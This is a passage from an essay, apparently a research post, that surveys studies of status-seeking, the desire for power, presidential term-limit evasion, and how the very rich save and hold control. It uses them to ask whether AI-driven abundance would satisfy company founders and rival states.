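Hardly anyone cares only about rank. To find out how much people care about it, the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health for a paper published in 1998. One question asked respondents to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they earned $50,000 a year and other people earned $25,000. In the second, they earned $100,000 and other people earned $200,000. About half chose the first world, where they were poorer but ahead of others. *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption* (Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman, 2005) gives the figure as 48%.

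People cared most about rank when asked about their own attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and least when asked about holidays. Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 follow-up, which Robin Hanson quotes in *Mea Culpa*, found that health and safety were among the areas where people cared least about rank. Abundance can therefore help most with some of people's strongest wants, such as long, healthy lives with plenty of free time.

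A later survey of the same kind asked the income question at two levels. A third of respondents preferred earning $50,000 and being ahead of others to earning $100,000 and being behind, and 48% made the same choice when the incomes were $200,000 and $400,000. Rank may matter more to people once they can imagine living comfortably, although Solnick and Hemenway found that respondents' actual incomes made no significant difference.

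Researchers summarise such choices as a *degree of positionality*, γ, which is 0 for someone who cares only about their own amount and 1 for someone who cares only about how it compares. With logarithmic utility, a person who has x when others have r on average gets

u = ln x − γ ln r.

In the Harvard question, choosing to be ahead halves x and cuts r to an eighth. Halving x lowers utility by ln 2, and cutting r raises it by γ ln 8, or 3γ ln 2. People who chose to be ahead therefore had a γ above one third, if they answered consistently.

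In the next example, two people start with 1 unit each and the total grows to a million. The table compares one person's gain from an equal split with their gain from a 1% share when the other person gets 99%.

| Degree of positionality | Gain from an equal split | Gain from 1% when the rival has 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.1 | 9.2 |
| 1/3 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| 1/2 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 2/3 | 4.4 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 0 | −4.6 |

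A person with a γ of two thirds would gain nothing by becoming 10,000 times richer if their rival became 990,000 times richer. If the other 99% of the wealth went to people they never compared themselves with, their 1% would be worth 9.2 to them, whatever their γ. So an actor that cares about relative standing can be content with a tiny share of the world, provided its rivals have less.

*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the surveys are a poor guide, because the answers depend on how researchers frame the question and what respondents know, and that people's actual choices show them pursuing real income. Migration supports this argument, since many migrants give up a respectable rank in a poor country for a place near the bottom of a rich one, though some of them may still compare themselves with people back home. But *Status as a Valued Resource*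 describes an experiment in which people from five national cultures gave up some material gain for status that brought them no money. How hard they strove for it varied a good deal between cultures. *Income-comparison Attitudes in the US and the UK* (Shigeoka and Yamada, 2016) also finds that Britons compare incomes more than Americans do, so γ probably doesn't have a single value for all humans.

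Anderson and Hildreth (2016), in *Striving for superiority*, studied respect instead of money. They put 226 students into groups of five and told each one, falsely, that the group had rated their status at 4 or 6 out of 7, and that the others averaged 4 or 6. Students with a 6 felt better when the others averaged 4 than when they averaged 6, though the difference was borderline significant (p = 0.051). Students felt no better when everyone had a 6 than when everyone had a 4, so they may have valued respect only when they had more of it than others.

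That reading is too strong, because part of the effect may have come from the prospect of leading. Anderson and Hildreth had told the students that the ratings would help decide who led the group in a later exercise. A student rated 6 was the likely leader if the others were rated 4, but not if they were also rated 6.

They also asked 715 people online to choose between two groups. In the first, the respondent's status was 5 and everybody else's averaged 6. In the second, everybody else's averaged 4 and the respondent's own status varied between questionnaires. When it was 4.08, just above the average, 53% chose the second group. Across all versions, the mean degree of positionality was 0.52. But 27% chose the second group even when their status there was only 3.33, which is lower than in the first group and proportionally just as far below the others. These respondents may have misread the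 question, compared the gaps in points rather than proportions, or liked to see the others brought down. I would therefore treat 0.52 as a very rough estimate.

### Neighbours and colleagues

Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) matched about 10,000 Americans in a national survey to average earnings in their local areas. Among people with the same income, those with better-paid neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as an equally large fall in one's own income, and the effect was stronger for people who spent more time with their neighbours. If that held everywhere, growth that raised all local earnings together would make nobody happier. However, people choose where to live, and no survey can fully account for their reasons.

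Card, Mas, Moretti and Saez ran a cleaner test in *Inequality at Work* (2012). A newspaper had put the salaries of University of California employees online. The economists told a random selection of employees about the website, and a few days later surveyed these employees and others. Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, those who had been told about the website were less satisfied with their pay and their jobs, and more likely to be thinking of leaving. Among people above the median, those who had been told were not noticeably happier.

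This asymmetry matters a great deal for how future wealth is divided. Anna and Ben can't both be ahead, but neither has to be behind. If most people resemble the Californian employees, an equal split would satisfy their positional wants. But Anderson and Hildreth's students seemed to enjoy being above the rest. The University of Vermont describes a later survey by Solnick in which Americans appeared to want to be "just ahead of the Joneses". For one household, a narrow lead is a limited want, but the Joneses may also want to be just ahead of their neighbours.

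### Whether people who have status want it less

*The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* (Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps, 2020) found that people want status more once they have it, unlike food. People who ranked high in their own groups wanted high status more than people who ranked low, and so did people randomly assigned to a high-status position.

*The more you have, the more you want?* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2020) reports a similar result for wealth. In a survey of over 1,000 Americans, those with higher incomes and higher social class agreed more strongly with statements such as "I want to have lots of money". The World Values Survey, which covered more than 150,000 people in 78 countries and regions, showed the same pattern. In experiments that Wang describes in *More you have more you want*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology,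 participants imagined starting a new life in a society called Bimboola, where chance made some of them wealthy. The wealthy chose among mansions, sports cars and luxury skiing holidays, while the others chose among shabby houses and old cars. Afterwards, the wealthy group expressed more desire for wealth and agreed more that their wealth defined who they were.

Two teams using different measures found no sign that having more reduces the desire for more. But their questions leave a large gap, because they don't separate wanting to keep wealth from wanting more of it. Someone who already owns a mansion can agree with "I would like to be wealthy" and mean only that they would hate to lose it. Keeping a position is a smaller ambition than climbing, though near the top it may take nearly as many resources, because the people below are climbing. Participants also gave up nothing by answering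 as they did. In Bain and Bongiorno's ideal-life survey, social position made little difference to who chose the top prize.

The later paper *Restless in an Unequal World* (Wang, Jetten and Steffens, 2022) suggests that people's surroundings also affect how much they want. Two experiments, with 321 and 596 participants, and a comparison of countries linked greater inequality to a stronger desire for wealth and status. PsyPost's *Economic inequality fuels desire for wealth and status reveals global study* reports that the comparison covered 73 countries and that the desire rose across social classes, for different reasons. If AI makes a few people vastly richer than everyone else, it could therefore increase the desire for wealth, even though abundance was expected to reduce it.

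The effect may be worst in people who already think highly of themselves. Association for Psychological Science's *For Narcissists, Social Status Overshadows All* reports that some researchers think status can satisfy such people only briefly, because hierarchies keep shifting. Dolan (2026), in *Status fuels narcissism and narcissism fuels the chase for status*, covers a study by the psychologists Christian Jordan and Nikhila Mahadevan, who surveyed 528 Canadian students three times at two-week intervals. Students who became more boldly narcissistic than usual later wanted status more, and those who felt high in status later became more narcissistic. Those who felt liked and accepted later became less narcissistic. Jordan calls the findings preliminary, and a four-week study of students is limited evidence about how founders change over twenty years.

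### Governments that want recognition

The political scientist Jonathan Renshon has looked for the same motive in states. In *Status Deficits and War* (2016), he estimated each state's standing from the diplomats that other countries sent it, and compared this with the standing among its peers that he would expect from its power. States that received less recognition than expected were more likely to start wars and smaller military disputes. Diplomatic postings are a crude measure of respect, and the link may not be causal, because a state's regime might make it both slighted and warlike.

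A state that wants the recognition its power deserves could in principle be satisfied, because its demand is limited. Rivals could give it a role in international decisions instead of territory. But a country that pulled ahead in AI would become more powerful and might expect more recognition, at the same time as other countries resented their own fall in the ranking.

Renshon also ran experiments with political and military leaders attending a course at Harvard, published as *Losing Face and Sinking Costs* (2015). Fear of losing status made them more inclined to put resources into a failing venture. Feeling powerful reduced this effect, so an established leader may behave better than one who fears losing their position.

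When a government competes for status, its president may feel the slights and enjoy the triumphs while taxpayers fund the effort and soldiers do the fighting. Voters may push in the same direction, as Solnick and Hemenway's respondents were more competitive about public goods than private ones. Status is also useful to a state because other states defer to one they respect and are slower to test it. A government that seeks prestige may therefore want only safety, and could stop if its safety were guaranteed in some other way. Individuals more often want the pleasure of rank for its own sake.

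### When the prize is leadership in AI

People can avoid competing for the same rank by entering different contests. A mediocre earner may be the best chess player in town, and a rich society has room for far more clubs, sports and arts than a poor one. I think this works well for most people. It would work much less well for the developers of advanced AI, because a system that led in general ability would also give its developer a lead in science, industry and weapons, leaving the runner-up few other fields to win. It would work somewhat better if leads prove short, or if different companies stay ahead at different things.

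Much rivalry is also local. PsyPost's *Respect matters more than money for happiness in life* (2012) reports research in which happiness depended more on respect from the people around us than on the status that money brings, and *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer* finds the same for self-esteem. A nurse whose colleagues admire her need not care who owns another galaxy. But founders of AI companies compare themselves largely with one another, as do Washington and Beijing. A handful of rivals can at least negotiate, and those who mind only being behind might accept parity, but no treaty can satisfy two rivals who both insist on being first.

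Drexler's point that wide gaps in wealth can coexist with a high standard of living for all still holds as a claim about how the losers would live. But a promise of plenty would discourage a runner-up from trying to take the lead only if a failed attempt would forfeit that plenty. A runner-up who would keep a comfortable share after failing risks little by trying.

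## Experiments on the desire for power

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that once people are moderately comfortable, they pursue power rather than wealth. If he was right, people would still compete amid abundance, but for power. "Power" can mean several things, though. A prime minister runs her own life, makes decisions that bind millions of people, and draws a salary. Someone who wants the job for the salary wants money, which abundance could supply. Someone who wants control over their own life, or *autonomy*, wants something limited, because they have only one life to run. A desire for influence over others may have no such limit, since there are nearly always more people to influence. Influence is also harder to share out, because when one person decides something for others, those people no longer decide it for themselves.

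### Paying to stay in charge

In *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013), participants played a game in which the person in charge could keep control of a decision or delegate it to a subordinate. People often kept control even when delegating would have earned them more money. In a lecture on the same research, Fehr (2010) reported that people with stronger *loss aversion*, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain, were more likely to keep authority. Part of what looks like a love of power may therefore be reluctance to give up what one already has, and a person with that reluctance may fight to keep an office without wanting a bigger one.

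In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) studied how much people value control over their own pay. Participants could bet that they would answer a quiz question correctly, or that a partner would, and they estimated the chance of each. To maximize their expected earnings by their own estimates, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant would give up 8–15% of expected earnings to stay in control. For example, such a person would choose their own 50% chance of winning $20 over a partner's 55% chance. An earlier version of the paper compared participants with people who had accurate beliefs and cared only about money. Overconfidence explained some of the extra bets that participants placed on themselves, but about a third could be explained only by a taste for control.

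Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that people value the right to decide apart from what it earns them. They acknowledged that their method could not show whether people wanted to affect others' pay or disliked having others affect theirs. Pikulina and Tergiman (2019), in *Preferences for Power*, designed an experiment to distinguish the two motives.

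### Paying to decide what somebody else gets

The Power Game pairs a participant, A, with a stranger, B. A can let both receive $12.30, or pay a fee and then set B's pay anywhere from nothing to $16.30. The fee varied from round to round, up to $2. In one round it was negative, so A earned 25 cents by setting B's pay.

Paying the fee never earns A anything, and neither option involves chance, so greed and caution can't explain why A would pay. Nor can a wish to control one's own pay, because A settles that in both cases. But A might pay out of generosity or spite, so the game has a second part. Suppose A paid $1 and gave B $9. Pikulina and Tergiman then offered A two fixed outcomes: $11.30 for A and $9 for B, or $12.30 for each. If A wanted B to end up with $9, A should give up the dollar again, but if A had paid for the pleasure of setting B's pay, A should take the $12.30, because the outcomes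 are now fixed.

Participants never learned whether they were really A or B, and the money they took home could have come from an unrelated lottery task. They therefore had no way to thank or blame a partner and little reason to worry about how they looked.

Of the 288 students, 28% paid for the power to set B's pay but not for a particular outcome. Including those who cared about both, 36% valued power. About 47% cared only about their own money. The 28% were willing to give up more than a tenth of their possible earnings to set B's pay, and then chose amounts across almost the whole range. But of the participants who cared about B's pay, 94% always gave B the full $16.30.

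Pikulina and Tergiman also changed the game to see what these people were paying for. Hardly anyone paid for power when the recipient was a charity instead of a person, or when paying only meant that a computer would pick B's pay at random. They seem to have wanted to decide a particular person's pay themselves. When the most A could give was cut to $12.30, about as many people paid, but they paid less. This might mean that people value power more when it has a wider scope, though the lower maximum also prevented A from being generous.

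In *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025), participants chose how to divide points between two strangers, and the division did not affect their own pay. They could give each stranger 2,000 points, or give one 3,000 and the other some different amount. A program adjusted that amount until the participant had no preference between the two divisions. It then asked how much the participant would pay to make this choice for a new pair of strangers instead of leaving it to another participant. Since the participant considered both divisions equally good, any payment would be for being the one who decided.

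The experiment involved 1,800 people in six countries, and the program found a point of indifference for 1,514 of them. Of these, 41.4% would pay to decide, 39.8% would pay nothing, and 18.8% would pay to avoid deciding. On average, those who wanted the power would give up 8.2% of their money to have it, and those who disliked it would give up 4.7% to avoid it. A taste for power is therefore common outside universities too, though it is usually mild and far from universal.

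The experiments show that many people desire influence over others, but they can't show how that desire changes with the number of people influenced, because both fixed the number under the participant's power at one or two. Someone who pays $1 to set one stranger's pay might offer only $1.10 to set the pay of a thousand strangers, which would mean that a single subject nearly satisfies the desire. Or they might offer $1,000, which would mean that the desire grows in proportion to the number of subjects.

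### Do people want influence or freedom?

In 2016, the psychologist Joris Lammers and colleagues concluded that most people want power so that nobody can push them around. According to a magazine report reproduced by C-SEB, a research centre at the University of Cologne, they ran nine experiments and found that employees with little power wanted more, but that gaining autonomy satisfied this desire and gaining influence over others did not.

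In one experiment, researchers asked half the participants to imagine having an autonomous job and offered to let them swap it for an influential one managing a team, with no rise in pay. The other half imagined managing people and could swap that job for an autonomous one. Benefits Canada's *Autonomy cited as key factor in improving job satisfaction* reports that 74% of the first group kept their autonomy and 62% of the second group gave up their influence for autonomy.

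These figures also mean that 26% of the first group and 38% of the second preferred to manage others. The gap between the groups suggests that people are somewhat reluctant to give up what they already have, as the loss-averse players were in Fehr's game. Even so, a quarter to two fifths chose influence over freedom, roughly the proportion who paid for power in the other experiments. The two lines of research therefore conflict less than they seem to, since most people can want autonomy while a large minority wants influence as well. The finding that influence doesn't satisfy the desire for power could mean that the people who gained influence had never wanted it, or that they wanted it and no amount was enough.

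Other work supports the idea that one kind of control can replace another. Association for Psychological Science's *It's All About Control* describes research by Ena Inesi and colleagues in which people with plenty of choice in their own lives strove less for power, and people without power wanted more choice. But power may be a poor way to get freedom. In *Gaining influence over others does not increase autonomy* (2017), Stefan Leach, Mario Weick and Lammers found no correlation between high influence over others and feeling free. A manager who seeks promotion to gain freedom may therefore be disappointed, conclude that the next promotion will bring it, and keep climbing for decades, even though what they want is limited.

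Bostrom and colleagues described a choice between certain power over one's own life and a 10% chance of power over ten lives. They take most people's preference for the sure option as a sign that the marginal utility of power diminishes fairly quickly. But the sure option offers autonomy, while the gamble offers mostly influence and a 90% chance of losing one's own freedom. Someone could refuse the gamble only because they value their freedom more than ruling strangers.

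Suppose a person values control over their own life at 100 units and control over each other person's life at 1 unit, with no diminishing returns. They would choose certain control of their own life, worth 100, over a 10% chance of controlling ten lives, which is worth only 10.9 even if the ten include their own. But they would give up that certainty for a 10% chance of controlling their own life and 1,000 others, which is worth 110. If they could rule a million people, their own freedom would make up only 0.01% of the total value. This person gives the answer that Bostrom and colleagues expect and still has an unlimited desire for power.

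A better question would be whether people prefer guaranteed power over one other person or a 10% chance of power over ten others, if their own freedom were secure whatever happened. Many people would probably want neither, but the choices of the rest would show whether their desire for influence diminishes as they gain more of it.

### From the laboratory to the presidential palace

Giving up a dollar to set a stranger's pay for an afternoon is very different from starting a coup, and such small stakes could mislead in either direction. Some participants may pay out of curiosity, and might not give up a tenth of their income for power year after year. But extra money matters less to people who have plenty of it. For someone with a relative risk aversion of 2, giving up a tenth of a $10 billion fortune reduces their utility by only a hundred-thousandth as much as giving up a tenth of $100,000.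 If their desire for power stayed the same, they would pay far more for it once they were rich. Being easily satisfied with money could therefore make a person more willing to pay for power, much as Russell expected.

Rulers also differ from the average participant because they sought office and won it. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found that people who valued power more put less weight on equality and were more favourable to government by strong leaders or the army. If the 41.4% who would pay for power were five times as likely as others to seek office, they would make up 78% of the candidates. The multiple of five is only an illustration, but even a modest difference would mean that rulers, on average, want power more than the people they rule.

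Presidents who reach the end of their last permitted term face a real choice between giving up power and trying to keep it. Versteeg and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, tracked 234 incumbents in 106 countries from 2000 onwards. Of those who reached the end of their final term, about a third tried to stay, and outside the strongest democracies about half did. None of those who tried simply ignored the constitution. Two thirds of the attempts involved amending it, while other presidents asked friendly courts to reinterpret the limit, delayed elections, or sought a successor they could control, as Vladimir Putin did with Dmitry Medvedev.

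About a third of the presidents who tried to stay in office failed, usually because of popular resistance. Others who expected such resistance may have left quietly, so more presidents probably wanted to stay than tried. Leaving on time also doesn't show that a president has lost interest in power, since a former president may still run a party or choose its candidates.

Presidents who tried to stay in office did not necessarily love power, however. Fruhstorfer points out in *Costs and Benefits of Accepting Presidential Term Limits* that a departing president loses protection from prosecution and a source of personal enrichment as well as power. Baturo (2010) similarly argues in *The Stakes of Losing Office, Term Limits and Democracy* that office is worth more where the public sector is large and corruption is common. A president who has stolen public money has good reason to fear an independent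 prosecutor, and the theft also shows that the office was valuable as a source of income.

Suppose a president cares only about staying out of prison. If she leaves on time, she has a 40% chance of going to prison. If she tries to stay and fails, the chance is 90%, but only a third of attempts fail. Trying to stay therefore carries a 30% chance overall, as long as success keeps her safe. She will try to stay even though she has no desire to govern, and from outside she will look just like a president who can't bear to give up power.

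The substitute test can help separate these motives if someone offers such presidents safety in another way. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) argue in *Dealing with Dictators* that new governments can make credible promises to outgoing dictators, and have done so in many transitions to democracy. The promises hold partly because the outgoing elite helps design the new institutions. A ruler who refused a trustworthy promise would probably want the power or the money. Accepting one proves little about a ruler's motives, because someone who helps write the next constitution keeps some influence.

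### What to offer people who want control

Sharing wealth would not by itself satisfy people who want control, even those whose wants are modest. The Lammers experiments suggest that most of them would mainly want a guarantee that nobody else could run their lives. Bostrom and colleagues recommend something similar, a guaranteed amount of power or a set of inalienable rights that leaves individuals in charge of their immediate circumstances. Everybody can have such rights at once, so they are far easier to share than high office. The rights would have to be secure, because a person who expects to lose them has reason to seek power in self-defence.

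Rulers with crimes to hide would also need a safe way to leave power, which is unjust to their victims but may be less harmful than a fight. People already in charge may demand more than newcomers would, if loss aversion makes them cling to authority. This may apply to founders who already control AI companies, and it is a reason to agree on limits before anyone knows who will hold the most powerful positions.

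People who want influence for its own sake are harder to accommodate. Some might be content to lead companies, clubs or religious communities that members are free to leave, depending on what they enjoy about power. *Allures of Power Data* (Gidseg, 2026) divides the appeal of power into knowing that one has it, having others know it, and having options over what happens to other people. Titles and ceremonies could supply much of the recognition without taking away anyone's freedom, but the options require people who are subject to them.

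A guarantee of personal freedom might even embolden this minority. The person who valued their own life at 100 units refused to gamble for power over ten people because they could lose their freedom. If their freedom were guaranteed, they would lose nothing by a failed bid for power. A settlement would therefore have to penalize such bids or make them unlikely to succeed, for instance by dividing authority among several bodies and stopping the rich from buying command over the courts or the army.

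## Financial records: what the very rich and company founders do with wealth

Tax returns and share registers record what people actually do with their wealth, including people rich enough to have met every ordinary want. Many of the very rich keep most of their money and go on adding to it, though one would expect a person who has enough to work less, spend the surplus or give it away.

### Why the rich save so much

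In the standard *life-cycle model* of saving, people save while they work to pay for retirement, and would ideally die having spent everything. Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, compared a version of this model with surveys of American households from 1983 to 1995. The model predicted too much wealth for the typical household and far too little for the richest 1%. Carroll then made the simulated households more patient, so that they cared as much about spending in old age as today. They saved more, but still much less than the real top 1%.

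The richest households did not run down their wealth after retirement either. Someone who wants to spend everything without outliving the money can buy an annuity, which pays an income until death. Counting state pensions and home values, Americans over 65 held about 55% of their wealth in this form on average, but the richest 1% held only 10%. Carroll concedes that annuity markets work badly and that rich people may want cash for a medical emergency. But medical costs can't explain a fortune like that of Bill Gates, then about $40 billion. At a 10% return, Gates would have had to spend over $10 million a day on things that don't last to keep his fortune from growing.

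Carroll concluded that the very rich value either wealth itself or something it brings them, such as power or status. In the simplest version of the model, a person who consumes c over a lifetime and keeps k has the utility

u = −1/c + ln(k + 1).

In Carroll's model, a person with 1 unit of wealth spends it all, a person with 10 units keeps 71%, and a person with 10,000 keeps 99%. Carroll notes that the model fits people who love money, want power, or hope to endow a university, because they all save in much the same way.

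Saving 99% of a fortune doesn't prove that a person's want is unlimited. People save nearly everything when their appetite for consumption fades faster than their appetite for wealth, even if both fade quickly. In Carroll's model, someone who starts with 1 unit would get 69% of the possible gain from 1% of a million units, about the same as anyone with logarithmic utility. If utility were instead −1/(2c²) − 1/(k + 1), where c is consumption and k is the wealth kept, a person with a million units would still keep 99% of them, but 1% of the million would have provided 99.99% of the possible gain.

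Rich people's statements about themselves are just as hard to interpret. H. L. Hunt, when he was the richest man in the world, said that someone with $200,000 a year was for practical purposes as well off as he was. He also called money a way of keeping score. He evidently had all the comfort he wanted, but he may never have been satisfied with his score. Andrew Carnegie and the mining magnate William Boyce Thompson each promised himself that he would retire at a certain level of wealth, then kept going when he reached it.

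### Heirs, business risk and control

Carroll found little sign that the very rich save mainly for their children. In a 1992 survey, only 2% of the richest 1% named leaving an inheritance as their most important reason to save, and only 4% put it among their top five. Eight wealthy people discussed their saving for three hours and never mentioned it. Among the wealthy elderly, those without children were no more likely to spend beyond their income than those with children, though the survey included few of them. Tax records for people who died in 1982 show that the childless left about as much as parents did. Some families clearly do save for their heirs, since at least 11 households on the 1995 Forbes list of the richest Americans included descendants of Pierre du Pont, who died in 1817.

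Business risk could explain some of the saving. A person whose whole fortune is in one company could lose it in a bad year, so they have good reason to build up a reserve outside the company. Money reinvested in the company would be lost with it. This motive should weaken once the owner sells the company and spreads the proceeds over many investments. Owners who keep accumulating wealth after such a sale probably want something more than safety.

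The wish to control a company is harder to rule out. Cornelius Vanderbilt, the railway magnate, observed that anyone who gives away surplus money gives away control with it. An owner who wants to keep the votes has to keep the shares, and as the shares rise in value, their recorded wealth grows without any decision to save. The owner may have only the limited want of running one company, but if that company comes to produce much of the world's output, satisfying that want would take an enormous share of resources.

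### When chance supplies the money

Fortunes usually go to people who have worked hard for them, so it is difficult to separate wanting money from having it. Lotteries help because chance decides who gets the money. They also directly test whether utility is linear in money, meaning that each extra dollar is always worth the same to a person. If it were, a windfall would not change the value of an hour's pay, and the winner would have no reason to work less.

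*The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) compared players in three Swedish lotteries who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Winners' annual earnings fell almost at once by about 1.1% of the prize, and the effect lasted more than ten years. A prize of a million kronor (about $140,000) reduced annual earnings by 5.5% of the average. Earnings fell mostly because winners worked fewer hours, and winners were no more likely than others to change employer or occupation.

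Americans respond more strongly. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2024) found that an extra dollar of unearned income in a year reduces a household's earnings by about 50 cents. In a 2023 draft by Golosov and colleagues, annual earnings fell by an average of $2.30 for every $100 won. They fell by $1.30 in the quarter of households with the lowest incomes before the win and by $3.10 in the quarter with the highest. The highest earners used more of the extra income to work less than to consume more, so well-paid people were no keener on money than everyone else.

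These results count against linear utility for most people, at least over the range of wealth the prizes cover, but they don't show that the winners had enough. Most Swedish winners kept their jobs, perhaps because they liked them or because $140,000 does not last a lifetime. Among Americans who won more than $1 million, earnings fell by less than $1 a year for each $100 won. Earnings can't fall below zero, so someone who earns $35,000 a year and wins $5 million can cut them by at most 70 cents per $100. The small drop therefore needn't mean that large sums make people less willing to stop working.

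The American lottery prizes were much smaller than founders' fortunes, with a median of only about $44,000 per adult after tax and about one in ten above $200,000. Founders can also earn far more by continuing to work. Suppose a lottery winner with $10 million can earn $50 an hour, while a founder with a $10 billion stake works 3,000 hours a year and raises the company's value by an extra 1%, which earns the founder about $33,000 an hour. If both have logarithmic utility, an hour's work is worth about two thirds as much to the founder as to the winner, even though the founder is a thousand times richer. If both have a relative risk aversion of 2, it is worth only about 1/1,500 as much. A founder with that level of risk aversion who still works 60 hours a week is probably motivated by something money can't buy.

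Lottery money does not seem to turn many people into founders. In both countries, winners' income from self-employment fell, and in Sweden it fell by a larger proportion than wages did. Several earlier studies, however, had found that windfalls make people more likely to start a business. Even if some winners do start one, the typical person with more money chooses more free time, while the founder of a large company has usually turned down many chances to stop.

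### What billionaires give away

If very rich people had satisfied their private wants and still had a cause to fund, we might expect them to give generously. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in the 2025 Forethought essay on convergence, estimated that billionaires own about $16 trillion and give away about $50 billion a year, or 0.3% of their wealth. With a real return of 5%, that wealth would yield $800 billion a year, so they give about 6% of what they could give without becoming poorer. If they spent little on themselves, their wealth would double about every 15 years.

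Billionaires may give little for different reasons. A satiable one with no strong cause may leave the money where it is, and one who loves wealth will keep it. A devoted altruist may give little now to give more later, since $1 billion invested at 5% grows to $4.3 billion in 30 years. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people with impartial aims to save more than others for this reason. We can therefore infer from the 6% that wealth has not yet led to much giving, but not how many billionaires are resource-hungry.

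Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. The many billionaires who have signed it promise to give most of their wealth to charity, either during their lives or in their wills. The promise isn't legally binding, and because signatories can wait until they die to keep it, a growing fortune doesn't prove that anyone has broken it. Carnegie could not stop accumulating wealth, but he still gave away more than 90% of his fortune before he died.

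The timing of gifts is informative because a donor who waits until death never sees what the gift achieves and, in the United States, gets no income-tax deduction for it. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes a model by the law professor Louis Kaplow that could explain why some wait anyway. In the model, people who value wealth for its own sake spend less and give less while they are alive, and so leave more when they die. So a charitable bequest, though generous, doesn't show that the donor would have been content with less. Someone who values wealth this way could resist any division of AI wealth for decades and then leave everything to charity.

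### Why unsold shares complicate the inference

A founder's billions are mostly shares in one company, and a 5% return on them is usually a rise in the share price rather than cash. To give the gain away, the founder has to sell or donate shares. If a founder owns 51% of a company and its value rises by 5%, giving away just that year's gain in shares would reduce the stake to 48.6%, and the founder would lose the majority. Selling a large block may also push down the price and lead to a tax bill, and the shares can lose their value before the founder sells them.

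Some companies issue two classes of shares, one of which carries most or all of the votes. Their founders can give away low-vote shares and stay in charge, so the wish to keep control can't explain why such a founder gives little. If a founder gives away many low-vote shares but keeps every high-vote share, the control test suggests that power matters more to them than money. Records that separate votes from economic ownership would therefore reveal much more than net worth alone.

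### Who chooses the risk

The people who might own most of a future AI economy are not a random sample of humanity. *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship* (Hall and Woodward, 2010) reports that, over 20 years, founders backed by venture capital received an average of $5.8 million from their companies going public or being acquired. Almost three quarters received nothing, and a few received over a billion dollars. For someone with a relative risk aversion of 2, founding such a company was worth barely more than a safe salaried job.

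A successful founder faces a similar choice each time someone offers to buy the company. Suppose a buyer offers $100 million to a founder who has $1 million in other savings. If she refuses, her stake will either grow to $10 billion or become worthless. With linear utility, she should refuse if she thinks the chance of success is above 1%. The threshold rises to about 50% with logarithmic utility and 99% with a relative risk aversion of 2. Anyone who becomes a billionaire this way must first have turned down the $100 million.

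Successful founders may have kept their companies because they were too optimistic, or enjoyed running them too much to sell, so their choice does not prove that they have nearly linear utility. They may also have risked less than it seems. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2020) showed that the cash pay of founders who stay on as chief executive rises substantially once the company has a product, so many of them no longer depend entirely on a sale.

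Direct measurements only weakly support the idea that founders love risk. *Risk Uncertainty and Entrepreneurship* (2017) describes an experiment that compared entrepreneurs with managers and employees. The entrepreneurs considered themselves less risk-averse, but when they played for real money they differed only in minding losses less. The sociologist Martin Ruef and a colleague found that a representative sample of Americans starting businesses was more risk-averse than other people, and suggested that many founders want something other than money. However, most new businesses are small, and their founders may have little in common with someone who seeks billions from investors.

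### Founders who prefer control to money

Wasserman (2008), in *The founder's dilemma*, described a choice between being "rich" and being "king". Founders who give up more of their shares to attract partners, staff and investors tend to build more valuable companies, but often lose the top job as a result. Wasserman (2017), in *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, tested this with data on 6,130 American start-ups. Having the founder still in control of the board and having the founder still as chief executive were each associated with a 17.1–22.0% lower valuation, most strongly in companies at least three years old.

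A lower valuation does not by itself show that the founder gave up money. A founder with 60% of an $80 million company is richer than one with 30% of a $100 million company. Founders may also keep control because their companies never attracted investors who would demand it. Wasserman's comparisons of the same company at different times help account for fixed differences between companies, but not for a decline in a company's prospects.

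Lew Cirne evidently came to care more about running his company than about money. He founded Wily Technology, gave investors three of its five board seats, and lost the chief executive's job to a manager they preferred. The company later sold for $375 million. Cirne admitted that he could not have built so much value himself, but he regretted the decisions that lost him the job. He funded his next company, New Relic, himself for as long as he could and kept control of the board, even when that meant slower growth.

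Wasserman analysed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s and found that most founders had given up management control long before their companies went public. In a talk called *Founder's Dilemmas*, he reported that almost half had lost the top job after about four years, and that three quarters of those had been fired. Founders who still run very large companies are therefore unusual. Some are exceptionally good at the job, while others may have fought exceptionally hard to keep it, and money would do little to content this second group.

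### How much selection could matter

People with unlimited wants can go from a minority to a large majority of a group if they are more likely than others to succeed at each stage. Suppose 25% of people have unlimited wants, a figure within the 8–39% range of answers in the ideal-life survey, and that they are five times as likely as others to found a company that attracts large investments. They would then make up about 63% of those founders (the odds rise from 1:3 to 5:3). If they are also five times as likely as the other founders to keep control until the company is worth billions, they would make up about 89% of the founders who do so (odds of 25:3).

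The factor of five is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| How many times as likely to pass each filter | Share with unlimited wants after one filter | After two filters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 43% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 63% | 89% |

Some evidence supports the second row. In investment data on 400,000 people, the economists Hvide and Panos found that those who owned shares were about 50% more likely to start a firm later. Owning shares is a sign of risk tolerance, which is not the same as having unlimited wants. Because it is an imprecise sign, the true effect of risk tolerance may be larger than the measured one.

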